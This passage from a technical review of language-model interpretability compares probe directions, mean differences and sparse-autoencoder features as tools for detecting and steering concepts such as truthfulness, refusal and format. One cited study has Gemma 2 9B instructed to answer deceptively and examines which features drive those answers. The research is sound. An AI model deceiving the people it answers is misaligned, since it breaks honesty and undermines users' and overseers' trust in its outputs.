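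Removing the direction at layer 5 lowered accuracy by 27.6 points on questions about following a route on a grid. Accuracy on logical expressions rose by 5.6 points, so the intervention hadn't simply damaged the model. Removing the same direction at layer 20 had almost no effect on accuracy on the route questions. A probe limited to that one direction also worked best at layer 5.

The same study found that in one part of another model, BAGEL, a similar direction could be read with 73% accuracy, but removing it did not selectively harm spatial reasoning.

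Gupta and colleagues found a second match between the tuned lens and an intervention, in multiple-choice questions. According to the tuned lens, Pythia-6.9B first moves the permitted answers, such as A, B, C and D, to the top of its predictions, then chooses among them in later layers. To test this, they took the activation at the answer position while the model judged whether a text was positive or negative, and inserted it at the same layer while the model answered an A-to-D question. The model still answered with one of the four letters when they inserted the activation in early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they inserted it in later ones. The switch came at about the layer where the tuned lens showed the permitted answers reaching the top.

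The last activation at that position determines the answer, so a switch had to happen at some layer. The evidence for the tuned lens is that it found roughly the right layer without intervening on the model.

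## Is the direction that best detects a concept the one that changes behaviour?

Researchers often train a probe to detect a concept, such as truthfulness, and then use the probe's direction to steer the model. This can work badly even if the probe is accurate and the concept affects the output. An example with two activations shows why.

Suppose a layer has two activations, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and a probe uses them to distinguish true statements from false ones. On average, *x*₁ is higher by 1 for true statements, while *x*₂ is the same for both. The difference between the class means therefore points along (1, 0). Within each class, both activations are normally distributed with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8.

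A detector that uses only *x*₁ has an AUC of 0.76. Because *x*₂ shares much of the noise in *x*₁, the score *x*₁ − 0.8*x*₂ cancels some of that noise. The class averages still differ by 1, but the variance within each class falls from 1 to 0.36. This raises the AUC to 0.88, the highest possible here. The second activation is a suppressor, like the person's weight in the cat example.

The best detector points along (1, −0.8), which is 39° away from the class difference. A push in this direction raises *x*₁ but lowers *x*₂, even though true statements don't have a lower *x*₂ than false ones. Whether this matters depends on what the later layers do with *x*₂. The table shows how much a push of length 1 changes the output in three possible networks.

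| Output | Push along the class difference | Push along the best detector |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| *x*₁ + *x*₂ | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| *x*₁ − 0.8*x*₂ | 1.00 | 1.28 |

The probe is equally accurate in all three networks, but pushing along its direction ranges from much worse to somewhat better at changing behaviour than pushing along the class difference. The probe's direction always looks better if the researcher checks the result with the same probe, because its score rises by 1.28 after a push along that direction and by 1 after a push along the class difference.

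With any number of activations, the best linear detector for two normally distributed classes with the same covariance is

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

where Δμ is the difference between the class averages and Σ is the covariance within each class. In the example, Σ⁻¹Δμ is (1, −0.8)/0.36. The detector is a filter in Haufe and colleagues' sense, and the mean difference is its pattern. The two directions coincide if the noise is uncorrelated and equally large in every activation, which is unlikely in a language model.

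### Comparing directions at the same side effect

Sadeghi and Becker tested directions between these two extremes. They added a multiple of the identity matrix *I* to the covariance:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

A small λ adjusts strongly for the noise, and a large λ gives nearly the plain mean difference. In the two-activation example, setting λ to 1 gives the direction (1, −0.4), which is 22° from the class difference and has an AUC of 0.84.

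They compared 14 directions in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. The two concepts were whether an answer to a question was true and whether a restaurant or shop review was positive. Any direction can look effective if pushed hard enough, so they measured how much each push changed the models' next-word predictions on 200 unrelated sentences. They then compared the directions at strengths that changed those predictions by the same amount.

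| | Best detector | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.96–0.98 | 0.60–0.89 |
| Steering effect on truthfulness, relative to the mean difference | 21–64% | 100% |
| Steering effect on sentiment, relative to the mean difference | 99–111% | 100% |

In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best detector was. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten layers of each model and got the same result in 59 of 60 comparisons. The exception was an early layer of Llama where the mean difference didn't improve truthfulness. Nearby layers of the same model tend to behave alike, so the 60 comparisons are not independent.

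They could partly predict the size of the gap from the angles. The detectors had cosines of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, so most of each push went in other directions. The limit on side effects allowed pushes along the detectors to be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as pushes along the mean difference, which wasn't enough to compensate. If only the part along the mean difference mattered, the detector for truthfulness in Qwen would have had 33% of the mean difference's effect, and it had 25%. In Gemma the prediction was also 33%, but the actual effect was 64%, so other parts of the push must have helped.

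The exact location of the best steering direction was less stable. For sentiment, an intermediate direction was 27–56% more effective than the mean difference. But the probe used up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the phrase "Overall, the experience was". When both used the shorter text, the intermediate direction's advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell to 31% in Qwen. Steering along a direction close to the best detector then had only 22–54% of the mean difference's effect, so the original agreement between detection and steering for sentiment depended largely on using different texts.

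The gap was smaller for a third concept, whether the model could answer a trivia question. Steering towards "unknown" turned some uncertain wrong answers into "I don't know". In Llama, steering with the mean difference did this for an extra 44% of those answers, and steering with the detector did it for an extra 32%. In Qwen the figures were 30% and 28%, and in Gemma both were 18%.

Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions from one model to another using linear maps fitted on neutral text. Detectors kept 81–91% of their advantage over chance. Mean differences kept 44–93% of their steering effect and did worse than the detector in 11 of 12 cases. Part of this loss may come from the maps, which fitted the test texts less well than neutral text.

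### Perfect detection of invented entities

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked a small model, Gemma 2 2B, questions about invented entities, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" The model made up an answer about 70% of the time. Yet from layer 5 on, a probe distinguished these questions from questions about real entities with an AUC of 1.000.

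The researchers built a refusal direction from the model's output weights, which contain a vector for each word the model can produce. They averaged the vectors for words that often begin a refusal, such as "No" and "cannot", and subtracted the average for words such as "Yes" and "The". They built a detection direction in the same way from cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" and confident ones such as "Paris". The cosine between the two directions was 0.12, an angle of about 83°. A second detection direction, the mean difference between activations for invented and real entities, had a cosine of −0.06 with the refusal direction. Adding this second direction made the model refuse less and invent more.

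The cosine of 0.12 may reflect the word lists more than the model. Both directions promote "I" and oppose "The", while the detection direction promotes "It" and the refusal direction opposes it. If the vectors for different words had equal lengths and were at right angles, these shared words alone would give a cosine of 0.11. Galeone and colleagues found values between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models and saw this as a consistent geometric pattern, but using the same lists in each model would tend to produce similar values.

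The detection direction also gave more control than the paper's title suggests. Adding the version built from words reduced made-up answers from about 70% to about 40% and caused no refusals on real questions. In a test with 20 invented entities, the model refused 60% of the time without steering, 85% with the detection direction, and 80% with the part of the refusal direction at right angles to it. This test is too small to show which of the two steers better.

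In a harder test, Galeone and colleagues rotated the detection direction 15° towards refusal. On the most plausible invented questions, the refusal rate rose from 13% to 60%, and the model wrongly refused only one of 55 real questions. They compared this only with no steering, so it isn't clear how much the rotation contributed.

The researchers used output format as their example of a single direction that could both detect a concept and change behaviour. When asked for JSON, a common data format, the model always wrapped it in code fences, the marks around a block of code. The researchers took the output vector for an opening brace and subtracted the one for a fence. The resulting direction distinguished fenced from unfenced answers, and adding it removed the fences from answers to all the test questions without making any answer wrong. None of 100 random directions had this effect.

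Galeone and colleagues tested and rejected the idea that a high cosine between the detection and control directions means a behaviour is easy to steer. For format, the cosine was 1 only because they used the same vector for both. When they built the two directions separately, the cosine was close to zero both for format (using the mean difference between activations for fenced and unfenced answers) and for refusal (using the mean difference for invented entities), although format was much easier to steer. Llama 3.2 1B also refused every invented entity without steering, despite a cosine of only 0.20.

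In these two cases, the steering direction's ability to detect the behaviour was a better guide. It detected format with an AUC of about 1 and invented entities with an AUC of about 0.7. Two behaviours are too few to show that this test works in general.

### Is the mean difference always the better choice?

The simplest rule would be to detect with the adjusted direction and steer with the mean difference. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Language Models Choose Sides* that averaging several detectors can also steer well. They gave models conflicting instructions, such as a system prompt asking for JSON and a user asking for plain text. Llama 3.1 8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of these conflicts.

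Just before the answer began, a covariance-adjusted probe predicted with 97% balanced accuracy which side the model would follow. A logistic-regression probe reached 92%. The mean difference reached 81%, barely better than the 80% from a baseline that used only the type of conflict and the wording style.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues then tried to make Llama follow the system prompt in four kinds of conflict. They excluded broken text from the results because one setting produced repetition loops in 98% of answers.

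| Direction added | Share of usable answers that followed the system prompt |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Covariance-adjusted direction | 15.6% |
| Average of four logistic-regression probes | 53.0% |

The covariance-adjusted direction separated the two outcomes best but steered poorly. The experiment didn't test steering with the plain mean difference, so we don't know whether that direction would have steered better.

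The best steering direction was the average of four probes, one for each kind of conflict. At a slightly lower strength, the average brought compliance to 39.5%, while the individual probes reached 11–26%. This may be because each probe included corrections for noise specific to its own kind of conflict, which averaging reduced while keeping what the probes had in common.

This success has limits. The researchers tested steering on the same four kinds of conflict that the probes were for, and the 53% is the best result from several steering strengths. Steering had little effect on two of the eight combinations of conflict and direction. In one case, the system prompt asked for the present tense and the user asked for the past, but the steered answer used the future. The automatic check counted this as following the system prompt because the answer had few past-tense verbs.

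A mean difference can also detect a concept without changing the behaviour researchers expect it to change. In *Representation Without Control* (2026), Walsh and Barkett studied the realisation effect, the finding that people take more risks after a paper loss than after a settled one. They calculated the mean difference between settled and unsettled outcomes in Gemma 3 4B from 756 pairs of prompts, and it also separated the two cases on new prompts.

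They then added this direction while the model chose how much to bet or invest. The median change was zero at every strength, and the average bet rose by 7 to 15 Swiss francs, on a scale up to 1,000, whether they pushed towards "settled" or "unsettled". When they asked the model to classify the outcome instead, pushing towards "settled" raised the share it labelled that way from 14% to 20%, and pushing towards "unsettled" lowered it to 12%. So the direction had some influence on classification, but if the model doesn't use this distinction when it chooses a bet, even a perfect direction for it shouldn't change the bet.

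Good separation can still be a sign that steering will work. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found that simple measures of separation correlated strongly with how well steering worked, even after they controlled for layer and dataset. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar correlation for separation along the mean difference. Both results are compatible with Sadeghi and Becker's, because a concept with widely separated classes may be easier to steer than one whose classes overlap, even if its best detector isn't its best steering direction.

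*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) adds that the mean difference works for steering when it lines up with the final step that turns activations into word scores. When they don't line up, a more complex probe may still be able to detect the concept, but adding the mean difference will have little effect.

### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, split the effect of a small push into three factors. They chose a set of words that express a concept and measured how much the push raised their total probability. For a push *v*, the change is approximately

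$$\underbrace{\sigma_p(Jv)}_{\text{capacity}}\;\times\;\underbrace{\sigma_p(r)}_{\text{responsiveness}}\;\times\;\underbrace{\mathrm{Corr}_p(r,\,Jv)}_{\text{alignment}}$$

The matrix *J* gives the effect of a small change in the activations on each word's score. The vector *r* is 1 for words that express the concept and 0 for all others. The standard deviations σ and the correlation are taken across the vocabulary, with each word weighted by its current probability *p*.

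Capacity measures how much the push changes the scores. A direction that later layers don't use has a capacity of zero, however well it detects the concept. In the four models that Shafran and Geva tested, capacity was concentrated in the equivalent of about 23 to 47 directions, around 1% of the total. Mean differences had 26% more capacity than ordinary probes.

Responsiveness measures how much room the text leaves for the concept. It is 0.3 when words of refusal have a total probability of 10%, and 0.01 when their total probability is 0.01%. While the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability added by steering went to words already among the model's top 2.5%. Steering is therefore unlikely to make a model refuse in the middle of a sentence where a refusal would make no sense.

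Alignment measures whether the push makes the right words more likely. A push can strongly affect the output and still make the wrong words more likely, or even make the concept's own words less likely.

Shafran and Geva tested the three factors (capacity, responsiveness and alignment) with 50 concepts and 16,000 texts, using mean differences as the steering directions. They sorted the cases by whether each factor was in its top or bottom quarter. Compared with cases where all three were high, low capacity reduced the steering effect by 84%, low responsiveness reduced it by 95%, and low alignment could reverse it.

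The best steering direction for a concept also varied from text to text. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in two different texts had a cosine similarity below 0.2. The best direction for one text had at most 40% of the best possible alignment in another. Any single steering direction is therefore a compromise between texts, which is another reason a detector that works well on all of them may still steer badly on many.

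They used the capacity results to build what they call causal probes. For each concept, they found the 128 directions with the highest average capacity and trained a probe using only those directions. Compared with ordinary probes, causal probes improved a combined score for concept and fluency by a median of 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama. Median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

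The gains are large partly because the ordinary probes steered so badly. Causal probes often did only about as well as the plain mean difference, so someone who only wants to steer has little reason to train one. Their advantage is that a single direction can detect a concept accurately and steer reasonably well.

### Why unregularised probes find unused directions

A probe may also point in a direction with little influence because of how researchers fit it. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied regression probes that predict a number, such as a person's year of birth. Ordinary least squares minimises only the prediction error. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights, with a strength λ. If the activations are expressed along uncorrelated directions, the weight on each direction is

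$$w = \frac{\text{covariance with the target}}{\text{variance} + \lambda/n}$$

where *n* is the number of examples. Without the penalty, a direction that hardly varies can get a very large weight from a tiny covariance.

Suppose the target has variance 1 and there are 100 examples. The network uses one direction and ignores another, whose small covariance with the target is due to chance:

| Direction | Variance | Covariance | Weight without penalty | Weight with λ/*n* = 0.1 |
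|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.297 |
| Unused | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.010 |

The unused direction explains only 1% of the target's variance, while the used one explains 90%. But the unpenalised probe gives the unused direction 33 times as much weight, so it points 88° away from the used direction. The penalised probe is only 2° away. The large weight does little harm to prediction because activation along the unused direction barely varies. But steering with the unpenalised probe pushes almost entirely in a direction the network doesn't use.

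Emneby and colleagues tested this in Llama 2 7B using the birth years of 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999. They gave the model a name followed by "was born in 19" and replaced the activation along the probe's direction with its value for another person. If the model uses that direction, it should predict the other person's decade.

They compared the probes with a direction trained to make these swaps succeed rather than to predict the year. The table shows squared errors. The error in reading the year is on a scale where the years have variance 1, and the error after swapping is in decades.

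| Direction | Error in reading the year | Error after swapping | Angle to the trained direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 | 85° |
| Ridge regression | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26° |
| Trained for swapping | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

Swapping along the unpenalised probe left the error at 13.7, the same as with no swap. Swapping along the ridge probe roughly halved the error, which was nearly as good as the trained direction.

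Testing a probe on new data sometimes reveals this problem. The unpenalised birth-year probe's error rose to 0.38 on held-out people, while the ridge probe's was 0.28. But in a small transformer trained on an artificial random process, the unpenalised probe predicted held-out data about ten times as accurately as the ridge probe and still had almost no effect on the output.

Emneby and colleagues tried many ridge penalties and kept the one that gave the best results when they intervened, so they didn't find the influential direction by prediction alone. Too strong a penalty made the swaps less successful again. For a yes-or-no target, an extremely strong penalty turns the ridge probe into the mean difference, so this drop matches Sadeghi and Becker's finding that an intermediate direction sometimes steers best. The theory explains why an unpenalised probe can fail, but doesn't guarantee that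 a penalised one will succeed. The experiments cover one language model and one kind of probe.

### What successful steering proves

If adding a direction changes the output in the intended way, and adding random directions at the same strength doesn't, then the later layers respond to that direction. This is causal evidence, but it doesn't show that the model relies on the direction when nobody is steering it.

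One reason is that many directions can have the same effect. In the first network of the two-activation example, the output was *x*₁, so a push of (1, 0) had the same effect as (1, −0.8) or (1, 5). Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove a general version for small pushes. If a direction has no effect on later layers, adding any amount of it to a steering vector doesn't change the result, so steering results alone can't identify a unique vector.

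They also tested five traits, such as politeness, in two models. Adding a random perpendicular direction to the steering vector usually made a negligible difference to the trait. Vectors from two different methods also had similar effects, even when they pointed in partly opposite directions (with a cosine as low as −0.54). This last result is harder to interpret, because the effects would also be similar if neither vector changed the text much.

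Steering can also push activations to values that they never reach by themselves. Suppose the output is

$$O = x_1 + \max(0,\; x_2 - 5)$$

and *x*₂ normally stays between −3 and 3. Raising *x*₂ by 10 will increase the output by about 5. But *x*₂ never affects the output in normal use, and removing it would change nothing. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, found a real case in which a published sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature made a model decline more questions only when they pushed it beyond its natural range.

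A model may use a direction even if steering along it doesn't change behaviour. The intervention may target the wrong layer or position, later layers may overwrite it, or the text may give the concept no chance to affect the output. The model may also have a backup, like the attention heads in GPT-2 small that take over when the three main Name Movers are removed.

Che and Li therefore recommend tests that use only values observed on ordinary inputs. To test a direction for unknown entities, they use a method they call installation, in which they take the direction's value from a question about an unknown entity and insert it into a matching question about a known one. In removal, they insert the value for a known entity into a question about an unknown one. Suppose the model declines to answer 80% of questions about unknown entities and 10% of those about known ones. If installation raises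 the 10% to 45%, it reproduces half of the natural difference.

In Llama 3.1 8B, installing a mean-difference direction had a strong effect and removing it had a weak one. In Gemma 2 2B, removal had the stronger effect and installation was weak. Results like Gemma's can occur if the model declines to answer only when several signals are present at once. Removing one signal would then change the behaviour, but adding one wouldn't be enough.

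A backup signal could explain part of the results in Llama, since adding either of two equivalent signals would work but removing only one would not. Che and Li also disrupted earlier activations in a way that changed the model's answers, then restored the direction's original value. This had little effect in Llama, though it should have brought back much of the behaviour if a backup were the whole explanation. Setting this direction to a natural value can therefore make Llama decline questions, but there is little evidence that Llama depends on it when it declines without intervention.

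## How can a feature that drives behaviour be told from one that only reports it?

Most of the directions in the previous experiments came from probes or mean differences, which need labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead gives researchers thousands of directions without any labels, so they have to work out which ones matter. An SAE is a small network that rebuilds a model's activation vector *x* from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once:

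$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first equation computes how strongly each feature fires, and the function σ sets most of these values to zero. The second multiplies each feature's direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, by the feature's value and adds up the results. A researcher steers with a feature by raising its value and ablates it by setting the value to zero.

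Researchers usually choose a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active or by checking whether its activity correlates with some behaviour. Neither method can distinguish a feature that drives the behaviour from an unused copy like *S* in the toy network.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an example from Gemma 2 9B. After "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model gave "Turkish" a probability of 34.9%. Ablating the feature that ranked first on a measure of association barely changed this probability, while ablating the one that ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%. They picked this example after seeing their results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

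### Input features and output features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish features that detect something in the text from features that change what the model writes next. They start by applying the logit lens to each feature's direction, which gives the 20 tokens that the direction promotes most. They then calculate two scores:

- The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that are also among those 20.
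- The output score measures what happens when they amplify the feature after the neutral words "In my experience,". It is the increase in the probability of the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens, with a small adjustment for its rank.

One feature in Gemma 2 2B, which fires on the word "primary", has an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model write "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another feature, which promotes "hair", has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it moderately produced a readable sentence about a girl's messy hair.

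Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and the reverse was true in the last third. Both scores were usually low in the layers between. A few features scored high on both, but they often promoted words that follow their main word. For example, a feature for "contact" made the model write "lenses" over and over.

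Dropping features with low output scores made steering more successful. Arad and colleagues counted how many of a feature's 20 tokens appeared in each steered text. The average was 0.5–0.6 for all features and 1.1–1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Dropping the same number of features at random made no significant difference. This test is somewhat circular, because the score and the count use the same 20 tokens.

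A more independent test used AxBench, a steering benchmark in which another language model rates the steered text from 0 to 2.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench reported | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| SAE features, rerun without a filter | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Mean difference | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| LoRA, which trains small additions to the model's weights | 0.60 | 0.58 |
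| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.08 | 1.07 |

The paper describes the improvement as two- to threefold, but that figure compares the filtered features with AxBench's published scores. Filtering raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31 compared with the rerun. The filtered average also leaves out concepts whose features failed the filter, while the other methods were scored on all concepts.

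### Can activations alone pick out good features?

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, show that choosing features by their activations can work well if the labels are good. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They treated each feature as a simple classifier that assigned a post to a topic if the feature fired on a large enough share of the post's tokens. They excluded rare tags and features with low output scores, then kept the 50 feature–tag pairs that matched best.

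At several of the sites, steering with these features scored about the same as AxBench's figure for LoRA, well above its figure for the mean difference. Prompting still scored higher. It also improved with the new labels, so part of the gain probably came from clearer concepts to steer towards.

More surprisingly, removing the output-score filter made little difference. The selected features also steered better than random ones when both kept their original, automatically written labels. This suggests that selecting by activation was itself enough to find features that influence the model's output. This may be because a text about baseball usually stays about baseball, so a feature that accurately detects the topic also helps predict the next words. For a behaviour such as lying, what the text contains and what the model does with it can differ much more.

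### Why a regression can't predict the effect of a push

Suppose two activations, *x*₁ and *x*₂, are equal on every ordinary prompt, and the output is *x*₂. A regression of the output on *x*₁ has a slope of 1 and fits perfectly, but changing *x*₁ alone has no effect on the output. The data would look the same if the output were *x*₁ instead, so more ordinary prompts wouldn't help. Only an intervention or a look at the network's equations can show which activation drives the output.

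Guo and colleagues prove more generally that observations alone can't determine the effect of pushing the activations in a direction in which they never vary. In their experiments, more than 99.9% of a typical push lay outside the directions in which the observed activations varied. The figure is so high partly because they compared prompts with the same answer and length, which left at most eleven prompts in a group.

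They also split the error of a regression into three parts. Let ρ be the change that the regression predicts for an intervention, and α the effect that the model's gradient predicts:

$$\rho - \alpha = s + c - e$$

The term *s* is the difference between the slope across prompts and the model's local slope. Suppose a feature is 0 on half the prompts and 1 on the rest, and the output rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends. The slope across prompts is 1, but slightly changing the feature on any of these prompts has almost no effect on the output.

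The term *c* comes from other activations, like *x*₂ above, that vary with the feature but that the intervention does not change. The term *e* matters for ablation, where the size of the change depends on how strongly the feature was firing. *e* is large if the feature fires most on prompts where the model is also most sensitive to it. For steering by a fixed amount, *e* is zero.

Guo and colleagues tested regressions on GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Llama 3.1 8B, with tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. For each task, they steered with the ten features that had the largest regression coefficients, giving 380 feature-task pairs. Depending on the model, the coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times as large as the real effects, and 21% to 50% of them had the wrong sign. Both *s* and *c* were usually about as large as the coefficient.

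Small groups of prompts can produce large coefficients by chance, and the gap was statistically significant for only 177 of the 380 pairs. But in simulations where chance was the only source of error, the typical gap was never as large as in the real data.

The gradient had the right sign for all 380 pairs. This was an easy test, because the pushes changed the probability of the answer by less than 0.1%, and a gradient is designed to predict small changes. With pushes as large as the feature's highest natural value, the gradient still had the right sign for 93% to 98% of the pairs. At five times that size, its prediction was off by more than half for 39% to 60% of the pairs.

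### Splitting a truth probe into features

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe that separates true statements from false ones in Gemma 2 9B. They instructed the model to answer deceptively and recorded whether it said "True" or "False" to 1,600 statements. They then ranked the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), once by how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe and once by how sensitive the difference between the scores for "True" and "False" was to the feature.

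The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200, though chance would give just 2.4 among the top 200. Tiwari and colleagues then removed sets of features and counted how many answers flipped. Removing 16 features near the top of both rankings flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that were high only on the probe's ranking flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

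The gap was smaller when they chose the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half. Shared features then flipped 12.2% of the answers, probe-only features 8.5% and random features 1.0%.

In another comparison, every set had 16 features:

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
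| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most closely aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The method that produced the set in the first row selected features based on both their alignment with the probe and how strongly they fired. The method used no information about the model's answers, yet its set flipped more of them than any other. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1%, so that direction does affect behaviour, but this doesn't mean that the features most closely aligned with it are responsible for the effect.

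Tiwari and colleagues also found that, in a test on 800 statements, removing the features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the removal biased the model towards "False" rather than making it more honest.

### Tracing two circuits in the same prompt

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), Palit, Draye and colleagues compared the features that lead to a probe's score with those that lead to the model's next token. They used a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but reconstructs what the feed-forward blocks compute, to trace how much each feature contributed to the score and, separately, to the token. They then removed features that appeared in only one of the two traces or in both.

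The results for two of the probes in Gemma 2 2B were:

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's trace | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the output's trace | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both traces | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

The separation is almost complete for toxicity, but removing the probe-only features for truthfulness still changed a quarter of the next tokens. In the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, removing those features changed no tokens, but it didn't change the probe's score either. That result isn't evidence of a separation, because the removal may have done nothing.

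A 100% change in the next token is also hard to interpret by itself, because removing enough features of any kind would change it, and the comparison didn't include random sets of features of the same size. The next token is a narrow measure of behaviour too. In one of Palit and colleagues' examples, a report quotes a toxic message and continues with the word "removed". Features that detect toxicity might have no effect on that word but still affect whether the model would agree to write such a message.

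### A reasoning model with readable but inert directions

In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) studied a 27-million-parameter network that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating two internal states, one slow and one fast. By the last step, probes of the slow state detected whether a Sudoku cell broke a rule with about 88% accuracy, and whether the network had found a valid path through a maze with 96% accuracy.

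Removing the probes' directions had little effect on the solutions, no more than removing random directions. Removing the whole slow state at every step lowered the share of correct Sudoku cells by 19 percentage points, so the state itself mattered. The network may still use the information the probes found, because the same information may remain available along other directions after the removal. A researcher could check whether it does by training a new probe after the removal.

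Rodrigues and Kang then trained SAEs on the states and removed the 50 most active features. Sudoku accuracy fell by 3.6 points, compared with 3.4 when they removed 50 random features. In a version of the network trained with a different method, the drops were 29.64 and 29.63 points.

Rodrigues and Kang replaced the original state with the SAE's reconstruction, minus the chosen features, and compared the result with an untouched run. An SAE never reconstructs activations perfectly, so the two drops may be nearly equal because much of both comes from reconstruction error. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing two reconstructions that differ only in whether they include the feature. Subtracting the feature's contribution from the original activation, as Tiwari and colleagues did, also avoids it.

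### What can ablation miss?

An ablation may have no effect because another component takes over. Suppose the output is *A* + *B*, where *A* is normally 1 and a later component computes *B* = max(0, 1 − *A*). Setting *A* to 0 raises *B* from 0 to 1, so the output stays at 1 even though *A* normally supplies all of it.

| Intervention | *A* | *B* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove *A* | 0 | 1 | 1 |
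| Remove *B* | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If component *A* produces the whole output in normal use and component *B* makes up any shortfall, removing either one alone changes nothing, so removing components one at a time can miss *A*. The backup heads in GPT-2 small play a role similar to *B*'s. Reducing *A* slightly also has no effect, so a gradient estimate can miss *A* as well.

Removing both components would reveal the backup, but testing every pair is rarely practical. An SAE with 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs. Alternatively, a researcher can remove *A* while holding later components at their usual values. This keeps *B* at 0, so the output falls to 0. But holding every later component fixed would also hide the effects of components that act through later ones, such as the S-Inhibition Heads, which steer the Name Movers' attention. The test is therefore worth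 running both with later components fixed and with them free to change.

Removing more features doesn't always have a larger effect, either. When Tiwari and colleagues removed increasing numbers of the shared features, the percentage of answers that flipped rose to 31% after 96 features were removed, then fell to 10% after 126. The last 30 features had been pushing the answers in the opposite direction.

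Ablation can also make an unimportant feature look important. If a feature is normally active, setting it to zero is an unusual change, and later layers may respond badly to it. Comparing against the removal of random features helps, but most SAE features are inactive on any given prompt, so removing random ones often changes nothing. Hoang and colleagues therefore chose random features that fired about as often and as strongly as the ones they were testing.

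In one of Hoang and colleagues' tasks, Gemma 2 2B had to learn from the prompt which arbitrary words stood for which labels. The researchers chose nine features for firing on at least 90% of the prompts. Removing these lowered accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing nine similarly active features left it at 94% on average. Choosing features by their activations again found ones that affect the model's behaviour.

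Normal-looking output is only weak evidence that an intervention has done no general damage. Tiwari and colleagues counted any answer of "True" or "False" as coherent. Every answer passed, but a model that chose between the two words at random would pass too. Their other checks are more informative. Removing 16 shared features took away 5.7% of the activation's length, while removing the 16 features most aligned with the probe took away 13.9% and flipped fewer answers. The shared features' larger effect therefore didn't come from a larger change to the activation.

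### Patching and ablation can disagree

Patching inserts values that the network produces naturally on other prompts. In the maze experiments, its results differed from those of ablation. Removing the slow state at every step lowered the share of valid paths by 32.5 points, compared with 8.5 for the fast state. But inserting the fast state from another maze at step 4 or later lowered the share by 43 to 56 points, while inserting the slow state had little effect until the last step.

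A likely reason is that the network can rebuild an empty fast state from the maze and the slow state, but a state from another maze contains the wrong path. Ablation then measures whether the network needs a state, and patching measures whether the state's content can change the answer.

The results of the maze experiments also depended on the measure of success. The share of correct path cells hardly changed after either ablation, because a path can be almost entirely correct and still have a gap.

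Patching can still put a network in an unusual state, because it may combine activations from two prompts in a way that neither prompt would produce. For example, inserting an activation from a French sentence while the network processes an English one may change the answer because the languages conflict. As a control, researchers can insert an activation from a prompt that differs in wording but not in the property of interest. If that changes the answer as much, the property isn't responsible.

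### Using gradients to narrow the search

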